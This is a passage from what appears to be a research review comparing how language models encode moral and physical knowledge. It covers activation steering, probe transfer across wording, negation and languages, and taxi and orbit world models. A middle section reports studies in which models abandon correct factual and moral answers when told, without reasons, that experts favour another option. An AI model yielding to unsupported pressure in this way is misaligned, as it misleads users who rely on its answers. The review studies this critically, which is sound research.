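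They then used photographs with one object to the left or right of another, and pushed the activation of an object's name towards the opposite side. In the median model, this reversed about 64% of answers, compared with 30% for random pushes of equal length. The pushes may have been very strong. In a related experiment, Kang and colleagues scaled the vectors to five times the length of the activation, whereas Yu and colleagues used at most a fifth of the activation's length.

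Their results on other questions are more telling, because the same kind of edit changed several answers in the ways that geometry requires, which a bias towards the word "right" would not do. When one object was on the left, pushing the other to the right made "far" more probable and "near" less so. Pushing an object into the space between two others made the model more likely to answer that it was between them. These models get positions from images, though, so the experiment does not show how a model uses physical knowledge learned from text.

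### Different yardsticks

The studies score their interventions in different ways:

| Study | What the edit targets | Score | What complete success would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | An object's position | Share of answers that reverse | Every answer fits the new position |
| An and colleagues (patching) | Coordinates | Shift in the answer | The answer is right for the new coordinates |
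| Konrad and colleagues | Sympathetic or condemning account | Share of the gap between two verdicts | The verdict matches the other account |
| Xu and Sun | Kantian or utilitarian reasoning | Gain over the rival theory | The gain that a prompt produces |
| Yu and colleagues | One moral foundation | Change in questionnaire ratings | Not defined |

Researchers can count how often an edit fails to move a cup from the left of a plate to the right, because that edit has a correct result. They can't count failures this way when they strengthen the care direction by 10%, because nothing determines how far the model's rating of a statement about compassion should rise. A half-point shift could be a strong result or a weak one. This difference is partly due to study design. Konrad and colleagues gave a moral intervention a definite target by using the model's own verdict on another text, and a physical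 study that asked how heavy something seems on a scale of 1 to 5 would have the same problem as Yu and colleagues.

After allowing for the different measures, the clearest remaining difference between the moral and spatial results is specificity. Directions for rival moral systems had much the same effects, while position vectors changed spatial answers in ways that depended on the position. But Xu and Sun's test has not been applied to position vectors. A physical version would shift an object's representation along the vertical direction and then ask the model about left and right. Kang and colleagues report that the horizontal and vertical directions are perpendicular, which is encouraging but not enough, because the moral directions in the 13-model study were also distinguishable.

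The position vectors also changed answers to several related questions, whereas the moral studies have only a loose parallel in the carry-over to Schwartz's values. We do not know whether a model steered to call an act wrong would also predict that the victim would resent it.

Tuning seems to make some physical information more accessible too, so its effect looks less specific to morality. In An and colleagues' English tests, the R² for coordinates rose from 0.17 in the base Qwen model to 0.40 in the tuned one, and accuracy rose from 55.5% to 62%. These figures do not show whether the tuned model relies on that information more.

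### One scale for both

Recovery could serve as a common scale. Kang and colleagues used essentially the same formula when they swapped activations between a photograph and its mirror image. The target is the model's own answer to a changed input, so the formula doesn't require an outside standard for how much a moral judgment should change.

An experiment could use pairs of short texts that differ in one fact. A physical pair might describe a crate of feathers and a crate of bricks, and ask whether the crate is too heavy for a child to lift. A moral pair might describe someone taking money from a drawer with and without permission, and ask whether this was wrong. Researchers would use half the pairs to build a heaviness direction and a wrongness direction, both by difference of means, in the same model and at the same token. They would then steer the remaining texts and compute

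recovery = (steered − original) / (changed text − original)

Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are −2 for the crate of feathers, 1 for the same crate with steering, and 4 for the crate of bricks. The recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. If the moral log-odds are −6 for the original text, 0 with steering, and 6 for the changed text, the recovery is 6/12, also 0.5. The raw shift is twice as large in the moral case, but in both cases steering produces half the shift that changing the text does.

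The analysis would have to exclude pairs where the model gives nearly the same answer to both texts, because a tiny denominator makes the ratio meaningless. When Kang and colleagues changed only the colours in an image, their ratio ranged from about −20 to 20.

Both domains would need random directions of equal length and a rival direction as controls. The rival for weight could be size, tested on large balloons and small anvils, and the rival for wrongness could be unpleasantness, tested on dental treatment and pleasant frauds. Follow-up questions would check whether the change carries over to related judgments as it should, such as whether a thin shelf would bend under the crate or whether the owner of the money has a reason to complain.

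The sameness view predicts similar recoveries in both domains and little effect from the rival directions, unpleasantness and size. The difference view would gain support if the unpleasantness direction changed moral answers nearly as much as the wrongness direction did, while the size direction hardly changed answers about weight. Running the same pairs with different narrators, such as a monk and a soldier, would show whether the wrongness direction's effect depends on the narrator.

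## Do probes still work on new text?

Researchers usually train and test a probe on examples from the same dataset, so the test sentences share templates and wording with the training sentences. A probe can therefore score well by relying on the templates. Text with a different source, wording or subject is a harder test. Only the difference view predicts that moral probes will lose more accuracy on such text than physical probes will.

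A probe's accuracy can collapse on new text even though the information is still there. Suppose the new text moves every activation by the same amount Δ, perhaps because every sentence now ends with a different question. The probe's score becomes

w·(h + Δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·Δ

If wrong acts used to score 2 and acceptable acts −2, and w·Δ is 6, the new scores are 8 and 4. The probe now labels every act "wrong" with over 98% confidence, so it gets half of a balanced test right. Wrong acts still score higher than acceptable ones, so raising the cut-off would fix the errors. The failure is worse if the probe's direction no longer separates the two groups, because then no cut-off will work.

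Comparing matched pairs of sentences avoids this problem because the shift cancels out. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one, also avoids it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every positive example below every negative one. In the example above, accuracy is 50% but AUROC is 1. The main studies of moral transfer use a fixed cut-off, while those on possible events and factual statements do not, so moral probes have been tested more strictly.

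### A new source or new wording

Shi's *Rule vs. Consequence* changes the source and the wording of the text in separate tests. The dataset takes scenarios from ETHICS, *Moral Stories* and *Social Chemistry 101* and asks about them in two ways. Rule questions ask, "Given the social rule that ..., is this action acceptable?" Consequence questions ask whether the action is acceptable "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Each kind of question covers equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions, so the framing does not predict the verdict, and a separate probe can be trained on each.

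In three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, projections onto the framing direction correlated at 0.88 to 0.98 with the framing and at most 0.03 with the verdict. Projections onto the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the verdict and hardly at all with the framing. The models therefore have at least two directions here, not a single scale of strictness. The two projections also barely correlate with each other, as Shi stresses, but this adds little because two projections that closely follow unrelated labels will be nearly unrelated themselves.

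Shi then steered the Qwen model along the framing direction at layer 10 by adding a vector about 14% as long as the usual activation. On rule questions, this raised the log-odds of "acceptable" by 2.0 for acceptable actions and 2.9 for unacceptable ones. Steering in the opposite direction on consequence questions lowered the log-odds by 0.6 for acceptable actions and 1.4 for unacceptable ones. At two-thirds of that strength, the effect was about 2.3 times that of steering in random directions. Overall accuracy rose only from 61% to 65%.

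These steering results are not fully consistent. In a layer-by-layer test, what appears to be the same steering at layer 10 lowered the log-odds for acceptable actions under rule questions by 1.1, whereas the main test raised them by 2.0. Deleting the two directions had almost no selective effect on the model's answers, so the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Shi trained the framing probe on all but one source and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was 100% on *Social Chemistry 101* and the commonsense part of ETHICS, and 90% on *Moral Stories*, but only 52% on the deontology part of ETHICS. In the deontology questions, both framings begin with someone's excuse and differ only at the end. The probe therefore worked well on new scenarios that kept the familiar templates, but dropped to chance when the templates changed. The direction learned without the deontology questions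 was within about 33 degrees of the original, so the failure could come from either a misplaced cut-off or a direction that no longer works.

Shi wrote 32 questions by hand, half moral and half legal, to test the probe on new wording. The table compares the activation probe with three classifiers that use only the words.

| Classifier | Original templates | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 100% | 59% (19 of 32) |
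| Hand-picked framing keywords | 88% | 75% (24 of 32) |
| Trained on single words | 100% | 50% (16 of 32) |
| Trained on word pairs | 100% | 44% (14 of 32) |

With so few questions, 59% is a rough estimate. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p out of n trials:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The probe got 19 of 32 questions right (59%), with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 74%. The whole interval is well below the original 100%, so accuracy really did fall. The interval includes 50%, so the probe may have kept no information about framing, but it could also still be fairly useful, with accuracy as high as 74%. Random guessing would get 19 or more right about 19% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests, because 20 of the questions form pairs that share a scenario.

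The comparisons with word-based classifiers are just as uncertain. The keyword detector got five more questions right than the probe. Even if it was right on every question where the two disagreed, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06, so the test could not have shown that keywords work better at the usual threshold. The probe's lead over the single-word classifier is only three questions. Shi reports that the probe beat the stronger of the two trained word classifiers by 15.6 percentage points, but that is its lead over the weaker one. It beat the stronger one by 9.4 points. Reliably telling 59% from 50% would take about 220 questions.

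The new questions also tested only the framing probe. The results show how well a model's response to a moral question's framing carries over to new wording, but not whether the verdict direction would do better.

Factual probes depend on templates too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Some probes were trained on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and others on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the directions learned from the two formats were almost perpendicular in much of the network, and probes trained on bare statements did much worse at certain layers when the question was added. When both formats ended with the same punctuation, the results were similar in the layers where truth directions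 emerge. Sensitivity to the template is therefore not evidence that a model encodes morality differently from facts.

### Negation

Poulis and colleagues also tested their probes on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In a tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a probe trained on plain statements was almost perfect on other plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. By the middle layers, the probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

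A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation has one component that follows truth however the statement is worded, along G, and another that reverses under negation, along P:

h = g t G + q t p P + (everything else)

In plain statements p is always 1, so both components match the labels perfectly and training has no reason to prefer one. If G and P are perpendicular and have length 1, the difference of means points along gG + qP, and a statement's score is proportional to

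t (g² + q² p)

For negated statements, the score is t(g² − q²), which has the wrong sign whenever q² is larger than g². Poulis and colleagues estimated how much of the truth-related variation each component explains. At layer 7, it was about 0.38 for the reversing component and 0.10 for the general one. With those values for q² and g², the score is 0.48t for plain statements and −0.28t for negated ones. At layer 12, the two shares are about equal, so the score for negated statements is close to zero. In the middle layers, the general component dominates, and the probe works on both plain and negated statements.

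The product tp is 1 when the city is in the country named and −1 when it isn't. In the early layers, the "truth" probe mostly detects whether a city and a country belong together. The same could happen with a moral probe. If it detects the idea of betrayal, it would flag "She did not betray her friend" as a betrayal.

None of the main studies of moral transfer trains a probe on plain moral sentences and tests it on negated ones, although Hämmerl and colleagues found that their older models' moral scores handled negation badly. A moral test would also need to separate negations that change what happened, such as "He did not steal the bike," from those that change only the verdict, such as "Stealing is not wrong." In the truth results, the same probe method gives opposite answers at layers 7 and 20 or so, so a moral probe and a factual probe could differ only because they come from different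 layers.

### A new category

Xu and colleagues trained a separate moral probe on each of the five parts of ETHICS and tested it on the other four. They used six models and took all the probes for this test from about 65% of the way through the network, where transfer was usually best. The probes did well on the part they were trained on, with accuracy in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model reaching 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism.

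Accuracy was much lower across parts. The probe trained on deontology got 67% on virtue, and the one trained on commonsense morality got 51% on justice. The probes also stayed confident when they failed. Xu and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

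They report errors above 0.4 for some transfers. A probe that was right 51% of the time with an error of 0.4 would have an average confidence of about 91%. They conclude that the models do not reduce ethics to a single dimension from good to bad.

The test does not support so strong a conclusion, because the labels mean different things in different parts of ETHICS. In the virtue questions, the label records whether a behaviour reflects a given trait, so a cruel act paired with the word "cruel" is labelled "yes". The utilitarian questions present two scenarios in random order, and the label records only the position of the better one. A perfect detector of wrongness would therefore do no better than chance on either task.

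Moving a probe from commonsense to justice is a fairer test, since the labels in both reflect something like approval. But the question changes from whether something is "morally acceptable" to whether it is "just", and the scenarios change too. A misplaced cut-off would produce chance accuracy with high confidence, but so could a useless direction, and accuracy alone doesn't show which is the cause.

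In checks after the main experiments, Xu and colleagues reworded test scenarios without changing their meaning. The probes' predictions for the old and new versions correlated only weakly. Steering the model along the probes' directions changed whether it preferred option A or option B, but did not make its moral answers more accurate. Each part of ETHICS has its own question template, so probes that partly detect the template would transfer poorly between parts even if the model had a single moral scale.

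Xu and colleagues applied the deontology and utilitarian probes to the same scenarios and found that when the two confidently disagreed, the model's answers varied more from one sample to the next (correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models). This could reflect a conflict between moral considerations inside the model, but at least one of the two probes is being applied outside the category it was trained on, where probes are often confident and wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that harder scenarios could also cause both the disagreement and the varied answers.

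The closest physical test gave better results. Lepori and colleagues built their directions from 70 sets of event descriptions in *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). Each set varies one detail of an everyday event to cover four grades of possibility, from baking a cake inside an oven (probable) to baking it inside a sigh (inconceivable). In that study, 149 people sorted the descriptions into the four grades, and did so consistently.

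Lepori and colleagues tested the directions on three other datasets. In one, events are impossible for reasons other than physics, such as biology. In the other two, inconceivable events give objects the abilities of people, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", whereas those in the training data put an abstract noun where a physical thing belongs.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction the new datasets covered, sometimes by a wide margin. Sentence probability is a strong baseline because it picks the sentence to which the model assigns the higher probability. The directions also beat random vectors and the main axes along which ordinary text varies.

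Vocabulary is unlikely to explain the directions' success, because they worked on two kinds of trick pair. Some pairs use the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so a classifier that only counts words gives both sentences the same score. Other pairs put a related word in the nonsensical sentence. For example, a microscope funds scientific research in the nonsensical sentence, and a traveller funds it in the sensible one. Choosing the more probable sentence worked well on the reordered pairs but tended to give the wrong answer when the related word was misleading.

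Moral probes need a test like this. "She lied to the killer to protect her friend" and "She lied to her friend to protect the killer" contain the same words, but most people would judge them very differently.

The directions also captured degrees of possibility. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple model that used three projections to predict the share of people who would call an event possible. For Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters, it predicted 0.99 for "clean a car", 0.94 for "clean a road" and 0.09 for "clean a cloud". The actual shares were 1.00, 0.97 and 0.05. A version based on sentence probability predicted 0.70, 0.62 and 0.57.

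In models below 2 billion parameters, the directions carried over poorly, and sentence probability was better than the directions at separating probable events from inconceivable ones. Lepori and colleagues suggest that these models have no single direction that covers both kinds of nonsense, the abstract noun in the oven and the laptop that goes shopping. The physical result therefore depends on model size, while the transfer failures Xu and colleagues found persist up to 72 billion parameters. This is some evidence for a difference between the domains, though the templates and labels cause problems at every size.

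Truth probes sometimes transfer even between unrelated subjects. At layer 25 of the tuned Llama model, a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. But transfer failed when the new task needed more intermediate steps. A probe trained on counting claims about lists of two cities got only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Reblitz-Richardson studies a similar problem with different types of moral sentence.

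### From English to Chinese

A probe that works across two languages with different scripts can't be relying on shared vocabulary. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, trained probes on a Llama 3.1 model in English and Chinese. For each of five moral foundations they had one probe for virtue and one for vice, and each probe had to tell its own category from the other nine. They then tested the probes in the other language and calculated

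gap = accuracy (English to Chinese) − accuracy (Chinese to English)

Only the probes for sanctity vice, which covers filth and degradation, transferred well in both directions. They must have detected something beyond particular words, though it may have been disgust rather than a moral concept. The probes for fairness vice, loyalty virtue and authority vice transferred poorly in both directions.

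For several other categories, probes transferred much better in one direction than the other. Probes trained on Chinese transferred better to English than the reverse for care and loyalty vice, with gaps of about 0.28 and 0.29. Probes trained on English transferred better for sanctity virtue and authority virtue, with gaps of about 0.30 and 0.22. Hu, Zeng and colleagues attribute these differences to culture. They suggest, for example, that the Chinese idea of care is broader than the English one because it includes the Confucian virtue of *ren*, or benevolence.

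The difference view predicts this pattern, but the labels could also have produced it. Another language model wrote the sentences around keywords from separate English and Chinese dictionaries of moral terms, so they are not translations of each other. The two dictionaries also sort behaviour differently. The Chinese one lists an expression for incorruptible officials under loyalty, while an English speaker would probably put refusing a bribe under fairness. The Chinese dictionary also lists public demonstrations as a vice against authority.

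An English-trained loyalty probe would therefore fail on a Chinese sentence about refusing bribes even if the model represented refusing bribes identically in both languages. The Chinese set was also more than twice as large, which may have produced better probes, though that can't explain the cases where English did better. Using translated sentences with the same labels would show how much of the gap comes from the model. Scoring the same activations with Chinese and English raters' labels would show how much comes from the raters.

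### When a learned physical world breaks

Some of the best-known failures on the physical side come from transformers trained from scratch on a single simulated or recorded world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan. The most accurate model chose legal turns 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, it looked little like Manhattan, and the model's route planning failed when they forced detours. They concluded that the model had no coherent map.

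Later work on the same kind of model has changed that conclusion. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) identified the taxi's position from the activations of a model trained on random routes, with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections. They also edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection. In 200 test situations, the model's next move then fitted the new location 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

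The errors came from difficulty tracking the taxi's position on unfamiliar routes. The shortest possible route for a test journey was typically 32 moves, while training journeys began 9 moves from their destination. Late in a long journey, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of test journeys, although a probe could still read the taxi's position 99% of the time. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys with an illegal move fell to 2.7%.

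Their defence of the internal map doesn't extend to every taxi model. In a model of the same size trained on near-shortest routes, they could read the position reliably at only 17% of intersections, so the original criticism may be right about models trained on that kind of data. The coverage of the training routes mattered more than the architecture, as the unevenness view would predict.

The taxi results also show that a model can fail on a new task while a probe still decodes the relevant information almost perfectly. So a model that changes its moral answers under pressure may still encode the information that a moral probe decodes.

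*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a deeper failure in a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. The model predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's laws should have needed only a few examples to do this correctly. Instead, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed with the group of solar systems tested.

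This test measures how a model learns a new task, so its results don't measure how accurate a probe on frozen activations would be. The model's design also seems to have caused much of the failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues point out in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring positions are close together. A linear probe on the token vectors recovered position with an R² of only about 0.86, which is too imprecise to calculate forces from distances.

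Liu and colleagues gave the model continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. Given a long stretch of past positions, the model fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it learned representations of Newtonian forces. Two models can therefore predict the same physical events well but encode them differently.

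These models never learned from ordinary sentences, so they can't show what a language model has learned about streets or gravity. But they rule out the idea that a transformer will learn a robust physical model whenever the world it describes obeys consistent laws. The difference view uses that consistency to explain why physical knowledge should be more robust than moral knowledge.

### Which shifts allow a comparison

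The table sorts the probe results by what changed between training and testing. It leaves out the taxi and orbit models, which have no moral counterpart.

| What changed | Moral result | Physical or factual result | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, with the template kept | Shi: 90% to 100% on three sources | Lepori and colleagues: new sources, but also new categories | No |
| Template or wording | Shi: 100% to 59%; Xu and colleagues: weak agreement after rewording | Poulis and colleagues: adding a question changes the direction | Only in that both suffer |
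| Negation | No matching test | Poulis and colleagues: reversed in early layers, correct in middle ones | No |
| Category | Xu and colleagues: 51% and 67% in two cases | Lepori and colleagues: directions carry over in larger models | Loosely |
| Language | Hu, Zeng and colleagues: gaps of up to 30 points | No matching test | No |

The difference view predicts that moral probes are especially fragile. The evidence on wording goes against this, since adding a single question disrupted probes for the locations of cities. But this evidence can't show which domain suffers more, because Shi measured accuracy on 32 questions about framing, while Poulis and colleagues measured angles and AUROC on hundreds of statements.

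Tests on a new category give the best comparison, and the physical directions did better on them than the moral probes. But the physical directions had three advantages that Xu and colleagues' moral probes lacked. Lepori and colleagues scored matched pairs, used labels that kept the same meaning across datasets, and presented sentences without a question template.

The first advantage could be removed by rescoring the existing probes with AUROC, without running the models again. If the commonsense probe ranks just scenarios above unjust ones with a high AUROC, its 51% accuracy came from a misplaced cut-off, and most of the apparent gap between the domains could disappear. If the AUROC is also near 0.5, the probe's direction does not separate just scenarios from unjust ones. Repeating the test with one shared question for both categories would then help show whether the template or the moral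 content caused the failure.

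## Do the model's judgments hold under rewording and pressure?

Users see a model's answers, not the activations that probes measure. If a model changes its moral answers more readily than its physical ones when someone rewords the question or disputes the reply, that supports the difference view. Few studies apply the same pressure to both kinds of question. The largest related study compares moral questions with general knowledge rather than physical commonsense, so it tests the three views only indirectly.

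### The same nudge for facts and morals

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions. Half of the factual questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and half from the humanities and social science parts of MMLU. The moral questions came from every part of ETHICS except utilitarianism. Every question had two options, A and B, and each letter was the benchmark answer half the time.

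The models then answered each question again, this time after a note saying that experts or most respondents favoured one of the options. The notes gave no reasons, came in three strengths, and supported either the benchmark answer or a different one. With three styles of prompt, this made 36 versions of each question and 972,000 responses in all.

Kim and Flanigan compare two rates. The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of right answers that a model gives up when the note favours the wrong option. The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the note favours the right option. Their ratio is

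A = BCR / HCR

A model that could tell good advice from bad would have an A well above 1. The table gives averages over the nine models for the strongest notes.

| | Facts | Morals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any note | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| HCR | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| BCR | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| A (average of the nine ratios) | 1.58 | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan measure a model's capability by its factual accuracy. On factual questions, A rose with capability (correlation 0.82), reaching 3.26 for GPT-4o, the most accurate model. On moral questions, A stayed between 0.92 and 1.17 and had almost no correlation with capability (−0.07). Their explanation is that models can check advice about facts against a stable internal reference but have none for morals. Models learn morality from people's varied judgments, so a report of what others think may resemble their training data. This explanation is close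 to the difference view.

The factual results vary across models, and three of the nine, including both Qwen models, have a factual A below 1. The difference between the domains is barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.049), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

### What the ratio measures

In every case that counts towards either rate, the note opposes the model's first answer. If the model's log-odds for that answer are L and the note lowers them by n, the model changes its answer whenever n is greater than L, regardless of the benchmark's label. A is above 1 if the model holds its wrong answers less firmly than its right ones, and equals 1 if it holds both equally firmly.

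Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are firm and 40 are loose. An opposing note changes 10% of the firm answers and 70% of the loose ones. We score the model with two answer keys. The first matches 54 of the firm answers and 20 of the loose ones. The second is unrelated to the model's answers, so it matches half of each group.

| | Related key | Unrelated key |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (firm + loose) | 54 + 20 | 30 + 20 |
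| Wrong answers (firm + loose) | 6 + 20 | 30 + 20 |
| HCR | 19.4 / 74 = 26% | 17 / 50 = 34% |
| BCR | 14.6 / 26 = 56% | 17 / 50 = 34% |
| A | 2.1 | 1 |

The model behaves the same way in both columns. With an unrelated key, A equals 1 by construction, whether or not the model has firm moral views.

An unrelated answer key would also produce an accuracy of 50%, and the models averaged 50.3% on the moral questions before any nudge. An A near 1 is therefore weak evidence for a missing moral reference. Accuracy at chance doesn't prove the key is unrelated, though, since a model could score 80% on one part of ETHICS and 20% on another.

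The factual results also support this. The smallest Llama model got only 53.0% of the factual questions right and had a factual A of 1.05. The next smallest got 57.8% right, with an A of 0.97. The lack of a link between capability and moral A is also unsurprising, because no model's moral accuracy exceeded 53.4%.

### Confident answers and shared answers

In one of two checks for other explanations, Kim and Flanigan kept only answers to which a model had given a probability above 0.9. The moral HCR for these answers was 41.2% and the factual HCR was 19.3%, so uncertainty alone does not explain why models give up moral answers. But they report no BCR for these answers, so A is unknown, and a model can be confident in answers that the key marks wrong.

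The other check used only questions on which at least seven of the nine models had given the same first answer. A was 1.77 for facts and 0.94 for morals. The models' answers to these questions matched the key 78% of the time for facts, but only 51% for morals. The filter therefore reduced disagreement between models without making the key more relevant to their moral answers.

The models were also not guessing. About two thirds of the moral questions passed the filter, but if all nine models had picked between the two answers at random, they would have agreed that closely on only 18%. The models had something in common that the answer key did not reflect, which could be a moral view or just a preference for one of the answer letters.

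Other researchers have found much higher scores on ETHICS. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports 73% to 84% on deontology and 73% to 79% on justice for three models, including GPT-5. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used base versions of two Llama models that Kim and Flanigan also tested. They searched for the set of labels that was most coherent according to each model, without giving it any human labels. These labels were about 80% accurate on deontology and justice for the 8-billion-parameter model and 94% accurate for the 70-billion-parameter one.

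GPT-4o scored 94% on commonsense morality in *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese version of the dataset, after seeing eight examples. If it had also scored 94% on Kim and Flanigan's commonsense questions, its overall score of 48.6% there would mean it scored only 33% on the other three parts.

Models scored lower on virtue. The three models Huang and colleagues tested scored 24% to 40%, in a sample where 88% of the items had the same label. GPT-4o scored 45% on the virtue part of *JETHICS*, which gives credit only if a model labels all the related examples correctly.

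The way researchers pose the questions may explain much of this spread. A deontology item in ETHICS may pair a request with an excuse, for example, and the label records whether the excuse is reasonable. Alizadeh and colleagues spelled out that question in every prompt. Without it, a model would have to guess what it was judging. A similar fault in the prompts might explain why all nine models in Kim and Flanigan's study scored near chance, though nobody has tested this.

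### What survives the objection

How often a model changes its answer does not depend on the key. We can calculate that share from the published rates:

share changed = accuracy × HCR + (1 − accuracy) × BCR

Opposing notes changed about 34% of factual answers and 37% of moral ones on average across the nine models. The gap between the two HCRs is larger, but it compares right factual answers, which change less often than the average factual answer, with moral answers that the answer key sorted into right and wrong more or less at random. GPT-4o changed 9% of its factual answers and 14% of its moral ones, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama changed about 11% of each.

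Kim and Flanigan write that moral HCR was higher than factual HCR in all nine models, but their figures show this in only seven. The smallest Llama gave up 68% of its correct factual answers and 12% of its correct moral ones.

The link between confidence and giving up right answers is better evidence that the two domains differ. Models gave up 58% of their least confident right factual answers and 19% of their most confident ones. For right moral answers the pattern reversed, rising from 20% of the least confident to 41% of the most confident. Higher confidence therefore seems to predict that a model will keep a factual answer, but not a moral one. However, these figures pool seven models, so the reversal could appear without being true of any single model if the generally more confident models also give way more on moral questions.

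Asking the models to reason briefly before answering made them less stable in both domains. HCR rose from 37% to 51% for morals and from 32% to 47% for facts. When GPT-4o could reason at any length, it abandoned 56% of its correct moral answers in response to expert opinion, compared with 10% when it answered directly. An instruction to judge independently of outside opinion lowered moral HCR to 16%, but it also lowered BCR to 17%. If the objection above is right, we would expect the two rates to move together like this whatever the model believes.

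### Retelling a quarrel

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests moral judgments in a more natural setting, using real conflicts, but does not compare them with factual judgments. The study collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose between five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or the post does not give enough information to decide. Another model then rewrote each post, and the four models judged it again.

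| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "everyone says I was right" | 10.8% |
| The point of view or style of narration | 24.3% |
| The model explains before it gives a verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions in a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of the effect of irrelevant edits to chance, because the models did not always repeat their own verdicts on unedited posts. On average, three runs on the same post failed to agree fully 8.3% of the time. But this figure counts a post if any of the three runs differs, whereas an edited post gets only one run, which they compare with the majority verdict. If a model wavers between two verdicts, the comparable level of noise is between one third and two thirds of 8.3%, or about 3% to 6%. Irrelevant edits therefore probably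 have a small effect of their own. It is clearest in GPT-4.1, which failed to repeat itself on only 3.9% of posts but changed 7.3% of its verdicts after such edits.

Retelling the story from another point of view has a much bigger effect, but some of it may come from the instructions, which the researchers also adapted to each style of narration. Moving or reordering instructions alone changes more than a fifth of verdicts.

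Most of the instability is in unclear cases. Edits of all kinds changed only 9% of a model's verdicts when it had first blamed the other person, but 54% when it had first blamed no one. This fits the compromise the early polls suggested, in which models apply something like a single standard to clear cases and vary on contested ones.

Newer models may be steadier. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. With so few pairs, a score of nine is compatible with a true consistency rate from about 60% to 98%.

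Framing could affect a verdict by changing which concepts are active in the model. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this with 54 moral prompts. They used the Transluce platform, which lists active neurons (single units inside the MLPs) and describes what each responds to. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. Some of the most active neurons had descriptions that instead matched the story's setting, such as the device that diverts a runaway trolley.

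Thirty-one of the prompts were versions of the trolley problem, each weighing one life against five. They varied either the device or the identity of the people. The model recommended intervening in 19, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite advice in 11. But Dasdan and colleagues kept only one response per prompt, and the model chose its words partly at random, so its advice might have varied as much if one version had been repeated. They also did not alter any activations. They therefore present the claim that a dilemma's wording selects the concepts that lead to the verdict only as a hypothesis. Konrad and colleagues' patching experiment on Gemma is better evidence that framing affects verdicts.

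### Physical questions in other words

Recent tests of physical commonsense mostly use typing errors or mixed sets of questions. In the closest match, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered questions from PIQA and three other benchmarks. They mistyped or swapped letters in a tenth of the words, or inserted fillers such as "um".

The best of four small models, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 89% of the original PIQA questions correctly, 72% with either kind of typing error and 88% with fillers. Typing errors lowered the four models' scores by 13 to 20 points, and fillers by less than 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to tokenization, which splits misspelled words into unusual tokens. Typing errors also lower stronger models' scores. GPT-5.4's average over the four benchmarks fell from 91% to 82% when letters were mistyped. When it reasoned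 before answering, the same errors lowered its average from 91% to 76%.

A fall in accuracy sets only a lower limit on how many answers changed:

fall in accuracy = (share that went from right to wrong) − (share that went from wrong to right)

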